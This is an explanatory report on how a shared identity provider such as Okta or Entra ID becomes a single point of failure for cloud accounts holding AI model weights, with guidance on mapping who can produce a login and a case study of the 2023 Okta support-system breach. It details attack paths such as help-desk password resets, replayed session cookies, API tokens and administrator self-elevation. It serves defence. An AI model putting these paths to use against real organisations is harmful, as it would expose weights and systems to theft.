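# Shared identity providers as a single point of failure across cloud accounts

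## How many cloud accounts come to trust one identity provider

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure usually divide their systems among separate cloud accounts, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the rest. They then often let staff sign in to all of those accounts through one identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID that confirms people's identity to other systems. This makes the identity provider a single point of failure, because an intruder who takes it over can sign in to every account that trusts it, however carefully the company separated them. This is an old concern in corporate security, but it has become more serious for developers of advanced AI, whose cloud accounts hold some files that they must not lose even once.

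### What a cloud account keeps apart

In this report, a cloud account is the unit that a cloud provider isolates by default: an AWS account, a Google Cloud project or an Azure subscription. AWS (2025) describes its version as an isolation boundary for identity and access management. Nothing in one account can reach anything in another until somebody explicitly allows it, so a company can keep its experiments separate from its live service by running them in different accounts. AWS argues that this separation can confine misconfiguration or malicious activity to one account. Giving a data store its own account also reduces the number of people who can reach and manage it.

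Few data stores deserve this more than model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that hold its abilities. RAND (2024), an American research organization, singled them out because everything expensive about building a model goes into them, including the data, the research, and the training runs, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and, by RAND's account, needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

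The owner cannot undo the loss either, because a company can't recall a copied file the way it can change a stolen password. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so a theft could go unnoticed, as SecurityWeek pointed out. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, so the argument for guarding weights rests largely on how much harm a theft would do. The same report predicts that stolen weights would carry the risks of openly released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

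This is why organizations keep model weights in their own cloud accounts. The weight environment is the set of cloud accounts that store model weights or can decrypt them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes much further and calls for systems that must read weights directly to be kept in air-gapped enclaves, each inside a single building, with everything else outside. Separate cloud accounts provide much weaker isolation, and their protection depends entirely on who can sign in.

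### One sign-in, from browser to role

Federation lets a system accept another system's signed statement of who a user is instead of checking a password itself. It replaces the cruder method of creating a username and password in the account for each person. The statement is called an assertion or a token, depending on the technical standard. It is valid for a limited time, and whoever holds it is treated as the user or application it names. According to AWS, it also carries attributes, such as the user's group or job title, that help the receiving system decide how much access to grant.

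To sign people in to AWS this way, companies mostly use SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an open standard for such statements that many identity providers support. Before anyone can sign in, the identity provider generates a metadata document, which includes the keys for checking the provider's signatures, and an administrator uploads it to the AWS account. The administrator then creates a role, a set of permissions that a signed-in person or program can take on for a limited time. The role has a trust policy, a short text that lists who may take it on, which in this case names the identity provider.

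After that, a sign-in runs as follows, in AWS's own sequence with a few details filled in:

1. An engineer opens her company's sign-in portal in a browser and picks the AWS console, the web page from which people operate an AWS account. The portal is normally part of the identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks who she is, typically with a password and a second proof such as a security key. Her browser now holds a session cookie, a value that lets anyone who copies it act as her until it expires or somebody revokes it.
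3. The identity provider writes an assertion that identifies her and lists her attributes, signs it, and sends it to her browser.
4. The browser posts the assertion to AWS's sign-in endpoint.
5. The endpoint hands it to the AWS Security Token Service. If the signature and the trust policy are in order, the token service returns temporary credentials for the role: an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token.
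6. The endpoint builds a web address from those credentials and redirects her browser to it. If her attributes match several roles, AWS asks her to choose one, and the console opens.

She never types an AWS password. This is convenient for the company, but it also makes the company dependent on the identity provider. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithSAML*, the reference page for the operation in step 5, a caller needs no AWS credentials because AWS validates the caller with the keys in the uploaded metadata document. AWS checks whether the identity provider signed the statement, but does not repeat the password check or ask for the security key again.

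The trust policy can be stricter, for example by requiring that an attribute for the user's organization have a particular value. This condition limits which of the provider's users may enter, but it does little against someone who controls what the provider puts in its assertions, because the attribute arrives in the same assertion as the name. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the sign-in with the user identifier from the assertion, so a false name in the assertion also appears in the log.

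The temporary credentials last an hour by default. A program can request a duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between one and twelve hours. If the assertion specifies an earlier expiry time, the session ends then. Cancelling the engineer's login at the identity provider does not by itself end a session that AWS has already opened.

### From one AWS account to all of them

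The sequence above relies on a trust inside a single account. AWS requires the SAML provider's record to sit in the same account as the role, so a company with sixty accounts has to create sixty records. AWS's *IAM federation* (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system) suggests this pattern for companies that want each account to manage its own permissions, or whose network administrators need slightly different powers in different accounts. The pattern also lets each account trust a different identity provider, which matters a lot for weights. But if all sixty records contain the keys of the same Okta tenant (one customer's own directory and settings inside a shared identity service, which Okta calls an org), the company has to maintain sixty records and still depends on one provider.

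In a variant, only one "identity account" trusts the identity provider, and people assume roles in other accounts from there. AWS reserves this for special cases such as short-lived test accounts or student projects, and warns that it makes auditing difficult.

For access by people rather than programs, AWS mostly steers customers towards IAM Identity Center, which covers a whole AWS organization, the group of accounts that one customer manages together. The customer connects it once to a source of identities, which can be an outside provider such as Okta or Entra ID, or Identity Center's built-in directory, in which case Identity Center is itself the shared identity provider. With an outside provider, sign-ins use SAML, and SCIM (the System for Cross-domain Identity Management) copies users and groups into Identity Center automatically. An administrator then writes a permission set, such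 as "read-only", and assigns it to a group in selected accounts. In each of those accounts, Identity Center creates a matching role whose trust policy allows access to people who sign in through Identity Center.

The account trusts Identity Center, which in turn trusts the outside provider. Someone checking who can use one of these roles will see Identity Center listed, and has to look in Identity Center's own settings to learn that it relies on Okta or Entra ID. These roles don't accept assertions sent directly to the token service, so every sign-in to them goes through Identity Center. Identity Center also takes only one directory at a time, which rules out the simple fix of pointing the weight accounts at a second directory within the same Identity Center.

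On August 10, 2026, AWS (2026) launched a feature called account access manager. Until then, according to AWS, customers could either federate into each account separately and define narrow roles there, or federate once through Identity Center, where they were limited to centrally managed permission sets. With account access manager, teams write their own roles in their own accounts, and a central administrator assigns those roles to Identity Center users and groups. AWS advertises "a single point of federation" as a benefit and charges nothing extra for the feature.

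Account access manager can use a role only after somebody adds a statement to the role's trust policy. AWS's *Prepare your IAM roles* gives this statement, which lets the service assume the role on behalf of users, and only for the customer's own account and application. The owner of a weight account can therefore keep a role out of the scheme by leaving the statement off. However, the same page recommends that customers change their role-creation workflows to add the statement automatically where they need it. A company that does this with a broad template could enrol the roles in its weight accounts without anyone deciding to. The standard statement also names an AWS service and no outside provider, so here too the trust policy doesn't fully show who can get in.

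AWS's documentation is somewhat inconsistent about when to use direct federation. *IAM federation* still lists a separate trust in each account as a recommended design for an organization with many accounts. The comparison in *Account access manager* lists the same method as suitable for workloads (programs), and AWS's general overview of federation reserves it, for people, for short-term and small deployments. The newer feature fits this more limited role, and a customer who follows the default advice today will end up with one hub.

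### Google Cloud and Azure

With Google Cloud's *Workforce Identity Federation*, an administrator sets up trust for the whole organization from the start by creating a workforce identity pool and connecting it to one or more identity providers. Google accepts both SAML and OpenID Connect (OIDC), a newer standard that does the same job with compact tokens. (On AWS, OIDC more often serves outside applications such as GitHub Actions, which builds and tests code.) After a user signs in at the provider, Google's token service verifies the resulting credential and exchanges it for a short-lived Google Cloud access token. Google doesn't store accounts for these users.

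Administrators can refer to the pool from any project in the organization, so no project has to set up its own trust. Each project has an allow policy that sets who may do what with its resources, and a pool user whom no policy covers has no access. A policy can name individuals, groups or attributes. In Google's own example, a policy grants access to everyone whose cost center is 1234, so anyone who can edit that field in the provider's directory can admit people to the project. For this reason, Google recommends that only authorized users be able to change the membership of groups that have access.

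Google also allows several pools, so a company can give contractors or a division their own provider. It cautions about providers that use a single issuer URL for all their customers, as GitHub and Terraform Cloud do. Checking only the issuer would accept a token from another organization, so the administrator has to add a condition that identifies the right tenant.

Azure customers have the least choice. Microsoft explains that every subscription trusts exactly one Entra tenant, though one tenant may serve many subscriptions. The subscription holds the resources and the role assignments, which give roles to identities held in the tenant. These identities include people and service principals, which are the identities of applications in the tenant. A company may have its Azure users sign in through another service first, but the subscription still relies on its Entra tenant.

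Moving a subscription to another tenant is possible but disruptive. People lose the access that their Azure roles gave them, key vaults (Azure's stores for keys and passwords) become inaccessible until someone repairs them, and administrators must re-enable or re-create the identities that Azure manages for virtual machines and other resources. Microsoft warns that Kubernetes clusters, which are often used to run large computing jobs, stop working. It is therefore better for an AI developer who wants weights under a separate tenant to put them there from the start.

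| Arrangement | Where the trust in the provider sits | What links a person to a role | How far one provider reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAML trust in each AWS account | In each account | The provider's own settings | Every account that holds its keys |
| IAM Identity Center with permission sets | In Identity Center, once | Assignments in Identity Center | Every account with an assignment |
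| Account access manager | In Identity Center, once | Assignments in account access manager | Every role with the required statement |
| Google Cloud workforce pool | At the organization | Allow policies | Every project whose policies admit the pool |
| Azure | In each subscription, for one Entra tenant | Azure role assignments | Every subscription attached to the tenant |

Whoever controls the identity provider can usually control who gets which role, whatever the third column shows. With direct SAML federation, the provider holds the list of who gets which role. In the other arrangements the cloud holds the list, but administrators usually write it in terms of groups, and the provider determines who belongs to each group. AWS presents this as a benefit of Identity Center, since a customer can control access simply by modifying users and groups in the identity provider, but an intruder who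 controls the provider can do the same.

### Why AWS recommends a central provider anyway

Centralization is still reasonable. *SEC02-BP04 Rely on a centralized identity provider*, part of AWS's published guidance on cloud design, rates the risk of not having one as high, with good reason.

When an engineer with separate logins in fifteen cloud accounts leaves a company, someone has to delete all fifteen, and a manual process will eventually miss one. If the company connects its identity provider to its personnel system, her departure disables her identity at the provider, and she can no longer sign in to any account that relies on it. The company can also set one policy at the provider for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof beyond the password, instead of checking that each account enforces its own. Sign-ins are also recorded in one log, where an analyst may notice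 an odd pattern across several accounts.

The argument about keys may be the strongest. A user created directly inside an AWS account can have a password and access keys that work until somebody removes or replaces them. These keys end up in scripts and on old laptops, and anyone who finds one can often use it without a second proof of identity. Federated users get credentials that expire within hours. AWS therefore tells customers to find and delete the old users and keys once federation works, and to block new ones with a service control policy, a rule that limits what the accounts in an organization can do. The usual exception is the break-glass account, a strictly controlled emergency login that a company keeps for when its normal identity provider fails.

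These reasons apply to weight accounts as much as to any others, and a developer who went back to local passwords to avoid the danger of a shared provider would probably be worse off. But the reasons support having a central provider and have little bearing on whether every account must use the same one. A personnel system can notify two providers when someone leaves, and a company can enforce the same sign-in policy in both. Running and monitoring a second provider takes money and attention, though, and would not be worth it for most of a company's accounts.

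### One source of trust

Suppose a developer has followed all the usual guidance. It has one account for its website, others for research, and a few for model weights, with no permissions running between them. Staff sign in to all of them through Identity Center, using the same Entra tenant. An intruder who breaks into the website account finds no path to the weights, as AWS promises. But someone who can sign in as an engineer with access to the weights doesn't need a path between accounts, because the sign-in gives them that engineer's access.

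An intruder might get that far by copying the engineer's session cookie, persuading a help desk to reset her login, or taking over the account of an administrator who can change other people's access. An intruder might also target the signing keys. Securosis' *Bring in the Fed(eration)*, an introductory course for cloud security staff, explains that the whole system depends on nobody else holding these keys. An attacker who obtains them can pose as the identity provider. AWS customers are responsible for periodically replacing the certificates behind the federation and the SCIM access tokens that let the provider write users and groups into Identity Center.

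The identity plane is everything that determines who can sign in to an environment: the provider, its administrators, its recovery procedures, its signing keys and the devices people use to run them. The developer's website, research and weights have separate accounts but share an identity plane. The accounts have no access to each other, but each gives access to anyone the same tenant approves.

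## Mapping who can produce a login to the weight accounts

A company with model weights usually keeps a list of the people approved to use them. The list leaves out anyone else who could sign in as one of those people or add themselves to the group that has access. For example, a help-desk worker who can reset an approved engineer's password has a way into the weight accounts, even if nobody intended this.

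Mapping who can produce a login to the weight accounts starts with the roles that can read or decrypt the weights, and any that can change permissions in the account, because their holders could grant themselves the rest. The first step is to list every person and machine allowed to take on one of those roles. The next is to add whoever can take control of something already on the list, such as a login, group, program or mailbox, and to repeat this until a full pass adds nothing new. One pass isn't enough because an administrator who can edit a group, for example, also has a password that somebody else can reset.

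The company then has six questions to answer for each role:

1. Who may take it on? In AWS the answer starts in the role's trust policy and, if the policy names only an AWS service, continues in the assignments in Identity Center or account access manager. Programs may also come in through OIDC or, if they run on machines outside AWS, through AWS's IAM Roles Anywhere service.
2. Which group or attribute grants the role, and who decides what that group may do?
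3. Who can change the group's membership, whether by hand, through a program or by editing a record that fills the group automatically?
4. Who can reset the password or authenticator (the phone app or security key that supplies the second proof) of anyone found so far?
5. Who can change the certificate that the cloud uses to check the provider's signatures? Administrators on both sides may have this power, and someone who can upload a new certificate to the cloud can make it trust a provider of their own.
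6. Who can take over the root user, the all-powerful login that comes with every AWS account, or the mailbox and phone number that can recover it?

### Group membership and password resets

Most of the unexpected names come from questions 3 and 4. AWS's *Delegated administration* lists the administrators of the outside provider, Identity Center, and Active Directory (Microsoft's directory software for company networks) as people who can give someone access to an account by editing a group. AWS therefore recommends assigning individual users rather than groups to the management account, which controls an AWS organization.

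In Entra ID, seven administrator roles can edit an ordinary security group by default, according to Compass Security, a firm that tests companies' defences. They include User Administrator, Groups Administrator and Intune Administrator. Intune is Microsoft's system for managing laptops and phones, so someone hired to manage laptops may be able to let people into an Azure subscription by adding them to a group. Compass says companies sometimes give these roles to the service desk.

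In one company Compass assessed, an ordinary group held the Owner role on an Azure subscription. The subscription contained a management link to a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory, in the company's own network. Any person or program that could edit the group, including low-level administrators and an application from outside the company, could run commands on that server.

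The Azure portal doesn't show all of these editors. According to SpecterOps, which makes software for mapping such connections, an application can add members to ordinary groups if it has any of several permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to manage Entra ID. Looking up which administrators can change the group won't reveal the application, so the company that owns the accounts has to list application permissions separately.

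Who can reset a password is similarly easy to misjudge. An engineer who can read weights in Azure often has no administrative role in Entra ID, because Microsoft runs the two permission systems separately. She then counts as an ordinary user in Microsoft's table of who can reset whose password, so administrators in six roles, including Helpdesk Administrator and Password Administrator, can reset hers. They can also change the phone number and alternative email address she would use to reset it herself.

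Microsoft offers a protected kind of group, called role-assignable. Only Global Administrators and Privileged Authentication Administrators can reset its members' passwords. Someone has to add members explicitly, because automatic rules could admit an unwanted account. A company can't convert an existing group to this kind, so it has to create a new one and move people over.

The map should also include people who could get a role on request. Many companies use Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft feature that lets eligible staff activate an administrative role for a limited time. If activation needs no approval, a help-desk worker could reset an eligible person's password, sign in as that person, and activate the role.

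### Administrators who can reach every account

Some administrators belong on the map even though no weight account lists them, because they run the identity provider or the cloud organization. Vendors openly describe the power this gives them.

An Okta super administrator can perform every administrative task in the org, according to Okta's *Standard administrator roles and permissions*. This includes resetting anyone's password and authenticator, editing any group, and configuring the application that sends staff to AWS. Only super administrators can appoint other administrators. They can also give Okta's support staff access to the org, according to Okta's *Super administrators*.

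Lesser Okta roles are often enough to produce a login to the weight accounts. Organization administrators can reset passwords and edit groups. An application administrator who manages the AWS application can assign people to it. If she manages every application under the same sign-in policy, she can also loosen the policy's authentication requirements.

On Azure, an Entra Global Administrator may start with no access to any subscription. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that they can turn on one setting in Entra ID to become User Access Administrator at the root, above every subscription in the tenant. They can then assign any role to anyone, including themselves. If they held the Global Administrator role through Privileged Identity Management, the Azure access remains after that role expires, until somebody removes it. Azure records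 the change in its Directory Activity log but not in the standard activity log, so a team that watches only the standard log would miss it. Every Global Administrator therefore counts as someone who can produce a login to the weight accounts, even if the subscription's own role assignments don't list them.

Google Cloud tells customers to assume that super administrators have full access to all resources in an organization, because they can give themselves any role in it. They administer Cloud Identity, Google's directory, or Google Workspace, its office suite. Every Google Cloud organization has to belong to one of the two, so a company whose engineers all sign in through an outside provider still has super administrators who can give themselves access to its projects. Some of them may have received the power to manage email. Google also exempts super administrators from single sign-on,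 so strict sign-in rules at Okta or Entra ID don't cover them.

Control of the company's internet domain can also give someone access to these accounts. Google warns that an attacker who can add records to the domain's DNS settings, which direct its web and email traffic, might be able to reset a super administrator's password. The map therefore also includes the people who manage DNS.

On AWS, users in the management account can get into the other accounts in several ways. When a company creates an account through the AWS Organizations console, AWS automatically adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which gives full administrative permissions to anyone in the management account who is allowed to assume it. Many companies also follow the break-glass design in AWS's *Authentication and authorization*, which puts an emergency role in every account for a few users in the management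 account.

Root users provide another way in. AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account* explains that administrators in the management account can change a member account's root email address centrally, and that someone who controls both that address and the account's primary contact phone number can bypass multifactor authentication. A company can delete a member account's root login, but if it has turned on central root management, the management account can allow password recovery again, and whoever reads the root mailbox can then set a new password. Administrators in the management account can also use central root management to remove a storage policy that denies access to everybody, so a company shouldn't count on such a policy to keep them away from weights.

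A company can let its Identity Center administrators work from an ordinary member account and keep most of their powers. According to AWS, users in that account can change the identity source, configure multifactor authentication, and manage permission sets for every account except the management account. They can also add people to groups. If an outside provider supplies the groups, its next synchronization would normally overwrite the change, but a few minutes of access might be enough to start copying weights. The member account therefore belongs on the map even if it contains no weights.

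### Tokens, personnel records, laptops and AI agents

An API token is a secret string that lets a program send instructions to a service. In Okta, a token inherits the permissions of the user who created it, and even a read-only administrator can create one. A forgotten token from a powerful account can therefore have more permissions than most staff accounts. The US Defense Department's security guide for Okta, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), states that nobody should create API tokens with a super administrator account.

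Okta's own software has made this rule hard to follow. Its on-premises provisioning agent copies user records between Okta and systems in a company's own network. Versions 1 and 2 of the agent need a super administrator account and create an API token during installation, according to Okta's *What Happens If the Super Admin Role of the OPP Agent*. Anyone who can read that token on the agent's server must also go on the list. Version 3 registers differently.

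Identity Center's SCIM tokens belong on the map too. AWS warns that an administrator who creates a token could use it to change groups, and it supplies a policy that blocks token creation in the member account where Identity Center's administrators work. The company has to lift the block briefly whenever those administrators replace an expiring token.

Many companies copy job titles and departments from their personnel system into the identity provider, where rules use them to assign people to groups. Editing someone's job title can then add them to a group, just as editing a cost center can on Google Cloud. Google advises against giving anyone administrative access to the provider, or to a system it relies on, unless the company would also make that person a super administrator. Few companies would make their payroll staff super administrators, but a rule that fills the weights group from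 personnel data gives those staff part of the same power.

Device management matters because engineers sign in from laptops that somebody else administers. The management system can usually install software on a laptop, and that software could copy a session cookie after the engineer signs in. In March 2026, SpecterOps added Okta, GitHub and Macs managed through Jamf, a widely used device management system, to its mapping product (SpecterOps, *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*, 2026).

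AI agents increasingly have identities in the same provider as the staff, for example through Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. SpecterOps argues that agents' delegated identities and permissions could create indirect routes to privileged access, SecurityBrief UK reported. For each agent, the company should record what it may do itself, whose permissions it can use, and who can change its instructions or credentials. An agent that handles password-reset requests can reach the same accounts as the help desk. Microsoft already recommends protecting automation scripts and applications that hold highly privileged roles as strictly as the roles themselves, and agents with such roles should be protected just as strictly.

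### An example with eight approved people

A hypothetical company has 40 AWS accounts, three of which hold weights. Staff sign in through one Okta org connected to Identity Center, and membership in an Okta group of eight approved people grants access to the three weight accounts.

The first pass finds those eight. The second adds five Okta super administrators, who can edit the group or reset any member's credentials, and 20 help-desk staff. Okta lets help-desk administrators reset passwords and authenticators only for members of groups they manage, but this company has put all employees, including the eight, in one such group. Four people administer the AWS management account and Identity Center. With no overlap, the total is 8 + 5 + 20 + 4 = 37 people.

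Three automated systems can also give someone access to the weight accounts. Two of them hold API tokens: a script that adds new employees to groups, and an old provisioning agent with super administrator permissions. The third is the HR synchronization, because a rule adds people to the weights group based on their job title.

Suppose the super administrators also run the servers holding both tokens, and the help desk also manages everyone's laptops. These people are already on the list, so the total stays at 37. But because of the HR synchronization, the company also has to add by name everyone who can edit job titles and isn't already on the list, so 37 is a minimum.

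The approval list contains fewer than a quarter of these people. Microsoft recommends that Entra tenants have fewer than five Global Administrators and fewer than ten privileged role assignments. Under its definition, a role can be privileged because it permits changing other people's credentials. As a rough yardstick for this Okta org, those limits would make its five super administrators one too many and put its 25 administrators far over the second limit.

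### Recording the map and choosing what to cut

A graph is the natural way to record all this. Each person, group, role, token, application, laptop or mailbox is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can gain control of the second. Everyone with a path to a weight role is on the list. For each edge, the company should note which setting creates it and when somebody last checked it.

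Some edges require two things at once. For example, an intruder needs both the mailbox and the phone number to bypass a root user's multifactor authentication, and an activation that requires approval needs a second person. The graph should mark these conditions, or it will overstate what one person can do.

The example then looks like this:

| From | To | Power | How to cut the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
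| 20 help-desk staff | 8 approved people | Resets of passwords and authenticators | Remove the eight from every group that the help desk manages |
| 20 help-desk staff | The eight people's laptops | Device management | Give the super administrators sole charge of these laptops |
| Script's API token | Weights group | Adding members | Assign the eight people directly, without a group |
| HR synchronization | Weights group | Rule based on job title | The same direct assignment |
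| Provisioning agent's API token | Whole Okta org | Super administrator permissions | Upgrade the agent and revoke the token |
| 5 super administrators | Whole Okta org | All administrative tasks | Appoint fewer |
| 4 cloud-organization administrators | 3 weight accounts | Administrator role, permission sets, root recovery | Move the accounts to another organization |

Software can find many of these edges. SpecterOps' BloodHound stores such graphs and searches them for paths. *Discovering Unexpected Okta Attack Paths with BloodHound* (SpecterOps, 2026) introduced a collector that reads users, groups and their relationships from Okta and can join them to data from other systems. In July 2026 the company added support for AWS and Entra Agent ID to the paid edition, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). Compass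 offers a free tool, EntraFalcon, that lists unprotected Entra groups with roles in Azure. These tools only read settings, so someone still has to find out who can edit a job title or answer the contact phone.

The company should remove the help-desk edges first, because they account for 20 of the 29 unapproved people and attackers have repeatedly talked help desks into resets. It has to remove both edges, because the total stays at 37 if it stops the resets but leaves the help desk in charge of the laptops. Removing both lowers the total to 17. On Entra ID, Compass recommends restricted management administrative units, which let only specially designated administrators manage the groups and users placed in them. It suggests role-assignable groups as an alternative for smaller tenants.

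The next step is to replace the group with direct assignments to individual users. AWS recommends this for the management account, but the reasoning also applies to weight accounts, and eight people are few enough to manage by hand. Direct assignment removes the script's token and the HR synchronization from the map, as long as neither can change anyone's recovery phone number or email address. Upgrading the provisioning agent and revoking its old token removes the last machine from the map.

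Root logins are also easy to remove. Once a company turns on root credentials management, AWS creates new accounts without a root password and won't recover one until an administrator allows it. This stops someone who has only the mailbox, but not the four administrators of the AWS organization.

Reducing the number of super administrators helps only if their new roles are much narrower. An organization administrator in Okta can still reset passwords, so demoting a super administrator to that role would not reduce the number of people who can produce a login to the weight accounts. Where someone has to keep that ability, the company can at least set up an alert for its use. Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices*, for example, recommends an alert whenever anyone changes an allow policy.

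After these cuts, the company has 17 people on its map: the eight it approved, five super administrators and four administrators of the AWS organization. Tighter permissions won't remove the nine administrators, because they can change the permissions back. To remove them, the company would have to take the weight accounts out of both the shared Okta org and the shared AWS organization.

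## Protecting administrator sessions: the 2023 Okta support-system breach

An Okta super administrator can give anyone access to the weight accounts, and so can an intruder who copies that administrator's session. In autumn 2023, someone hijacked sessions at several Okta customers without needing a password or a security key, using session tokens from files the customers had sent to Okta's support staff.

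### From a saved password to five hijacked sessions

Okta's support system is separate from the one that signs people in. In 2023, the support system contained a service account, a login meant for software, that could view and update customers' cases. Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, traced the breach to this account in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved to that Google account. Bradbury thought it most likely that someone had then broken into the Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

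From September 28 to October 17, 2023, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files (HTTP archives), recordings of the traffic between a browser and a website. Support staff ask for them to diagnose problems with a web page. If the user is signed in while recording, the file can also contain their session cookie. The intruder took session tokens from these files and used them to hijack sessions at five customers. Three of the five published accounts of what happened: the password manager company 1Password, the security company BeyondTrust, and Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network.

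At the end of November, Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing the names and email addresses of everyone who used its support system (*October Customer Support Security Incident*, 2023). Okta's investigators had underestimated the download because they recreated the report with its filters on, while the intruder had removed the filters. They noticed the error only when they compared file sizes. The report contained no passwords, and for 99.6% of users the only contact details were a name and an email address. But many of the users were Okta administrators, so the list was useful to anyone planning to phish them or call their help desks. Customers in two US government environments were not affected because they use a separate support system, which the intruder did not enter.

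### Why Okta missed the downloads for 14 days

1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, and BeyondTrust did so on October 2. Okta's security team met with 1Password four times in four days but suspected that the cause was malware or phishing at 1Password.

When someone opened a file from within a support case, Okta's support system logged an event tied to that file. The intruder instead used a separate Files tab, which produced a different type of event with a different record ID. Okta's investigators looked at who had opened the cases and then at the logs linked to those cases, so for 14 days they did not see the downloads. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave them an IP address that the intruder had used. Searching for that address led them to the events they had missed and, on October 16, to the service account.

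1Password, an Okta customer, ran into the same problem. According to its *Security Incident report* (2023), staff downloaded their own file from the support case to test whether Okta's log would record it. The log recorded their download but had no entry for anyone at Okta opening the file before the attack. The staff therefore suspected the employee's laptop, which had uploaded the file over hotel Wi-Fi. A scan with the free version of Malwarebytes found nothing, but malware remained their leading theory until Okta admitted the breach. Their test was sensible, but it only covered the download route that the intruder had avoided.

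BeyondTrust (2023) worked out the cause sooner. Its administrator signed in with FIDO2, a standard for phishing-resistant authentication, so the company could rule out a fake sign-in page that relays the victim's login. It also found no sign of a break-in on the administrator's systems, but found a HAR file made for Okta support. By October 3 it had told Okta that the support organization was probably compromised, which Okta confirmed 16 days later. In the meantime BeyondTrust asked for Okta's support logs. Its chief technology officer, Marc Maiffret, told TechTarget that some of BeyondTrust's own requests for files were missing from them. In any investigation, a customer can check the provider's log for actions the customer knows it took. If some are missing, an intruder's actions may be missing too.

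Okta disabled the service account on October 17 and revoked the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had downloaded. A day later, it found that its logs lacked the intruder's final hours of access. The missing entries showed that the intruder had downloaded more files, and Okta revoked the tokens in those on October 19, the day it identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. Cloudflare had seen the intruder in its Okta org on October 18, so a token that Okta had overlooked probably still worked after the service account was disabled.

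### How far a copied cookie got

BeyondTrust's administrator uploaded the HAR file on October 2, and within 30 minutes somebody was using its cookie from an IP address in Malaysia. The intruder then tried four things:

1. Opening the Admin Console, the web page for managing an Okta org. Okta accepted the session as genuine, but BeyondTrust had set its own rule that only company-managed devices running the Okta Verify app could open the console, so the attempt failed.
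2. Requesting a report on the health of users' passwords by calling the address behind the console directly.
3. Opening the main Okta dashboard. Okta treated this as a new sign-in and asked for multifactor authentication.
4. Creating an account through Okta's official API, the interface that programs use to give it instructions. This worked. The intruder named the account "svc_network_backup" to resemble the company's existing service accounts.

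The device rule kept the intruder out of the console page where administrators create accounts, but it didn't apply to API requests, so the intruder could still create an account through the API. BeyondTrust explains that only the global session policy, which is often looser, covers API requests made with a session cookie.

BeyondTrust disabled the new account before anyone used it. It isn't clear how much power the account would have had. Maiffret told Krebs on Security (2023) that the intruder was trying to create an all-powerful administrator, while BeyondTrust's written timeline describes only a fake service account. The company credits a monitoring product it sells with raising the alarm. But the main warning sign was that the administrator's session was active in a country where he or she had never signed in, which other customers could have spotted in their Okta logs.

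FIDO2 did not prevent any of this because multifactor authentication checks a person at sign-in. Once that check succeeds, Okta accepts the session cookie on later requests without requiring the security key again. Helme (2026) explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that an attacker who replays a cookie does not need to phish the user or defeat a passkey. Strong authentication helps against a stolen cookie only when something forces a fresh sign-in, as the dashboard did here.

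At 1Password, the intruder used the copied session to enter the administrative portal. The intruder changed and activated an existing connection between 1Password's Okta org and its Google environment, then requested a list of administrators. Okta sent an email about the list to the employee whose session had been copied. The employee hadn't requested a list and raised the alarm. The intruder had also looked at groups and taken other minor actions that left no entries in the log 1Password could see.

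The change to the Google connection could have given the intruder access to the company's cloud accounts. An Okta org can let another identity provider authenticate a user and then sign that user in to AWS, so someone who controlled such a connection could have signed in to AWS as an engineer. The 1Password report compares this with a known campaign in which attackers took over super administrators' accounts and added a second identity provider to impersonate staff. On October 2 the intruder came back and tried to sign in through the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it. 1Password (2023) later confirmed that its Google environment was unaffected and that nobody had accessed its users' data.

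The breach showed how an attacker could use a support file to reach a company's cloud accounts, but no named victim reported losing all its cloud accounts. This evidence comes mostly from the victims, who had customers to reassure, and two of the five did not publish a report of what happened. The named victims also reacted quickly, and a company that missed the email or the login from Malaysia might have had a worse outcome.

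### Cloudflare's second intrusion

*How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) describes the first intrusion at Cloudflare. The intruder used an open session with administrative privileges and compromised two employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned it, and believed it had shut the intruder out before they gained lasting access. Physical security keys had protected the company during an Okta breach in January 2022, but they could not help against a session that was already open.

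The intruder had also obtained credentials for other systems, and Cloudflare set out to rotate all of them (replace them and disable the old versions), which meant rotating thousands. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed one access token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed that nobody used them. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which holds its internal wiki, bug tracker (Jira) and source code. One service account had administrative rights in Jira, another could read the source code, and the third belonged to an AWS environment.

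On November 14, four weeks after the first intrusion, somebody began trying these credentials. The logins to Cloudflare's customer dashboard and to Okta failed. The AWS login worked, but that environment ran only an app marketplace. It had no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's global network, so the intruder could not get any further from there.

The next day the intruder got into the Atlassian software, and had a week there before Cloudflare noticed:

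| What the intruder opened | Number | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jira tickets | 36 | 2,059,357 |
| Wiki pages | 202 | 194,100 |
| Source code repositories | 120 | 11,904 |

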